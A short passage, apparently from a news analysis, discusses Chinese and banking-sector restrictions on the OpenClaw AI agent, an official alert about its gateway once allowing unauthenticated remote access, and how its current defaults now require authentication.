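One of the Chinese complaints no longer matches the documentation. Cui describes an official alert that the default settings exposed many systems to the internet and allowed remote access without authentication. The gateway can now be opened to other computers only with working authentication. It has been local-only by default since early 2026 at the latest, so the alert may have described common mistakes by owners rather than the original settings.

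None of the authorities or companies discussed here appears to have loosened its rules because of version 2.0. China may have withdrawn its private notices without announcing it, but the May guidelines don't require it to withdraw them. A state bank could follow the guidelines by running a Chinese agent on its own servers while still banning OpenClaw. The clearest tightening since August came from the large US banks that restricted customers' agents in October and November.
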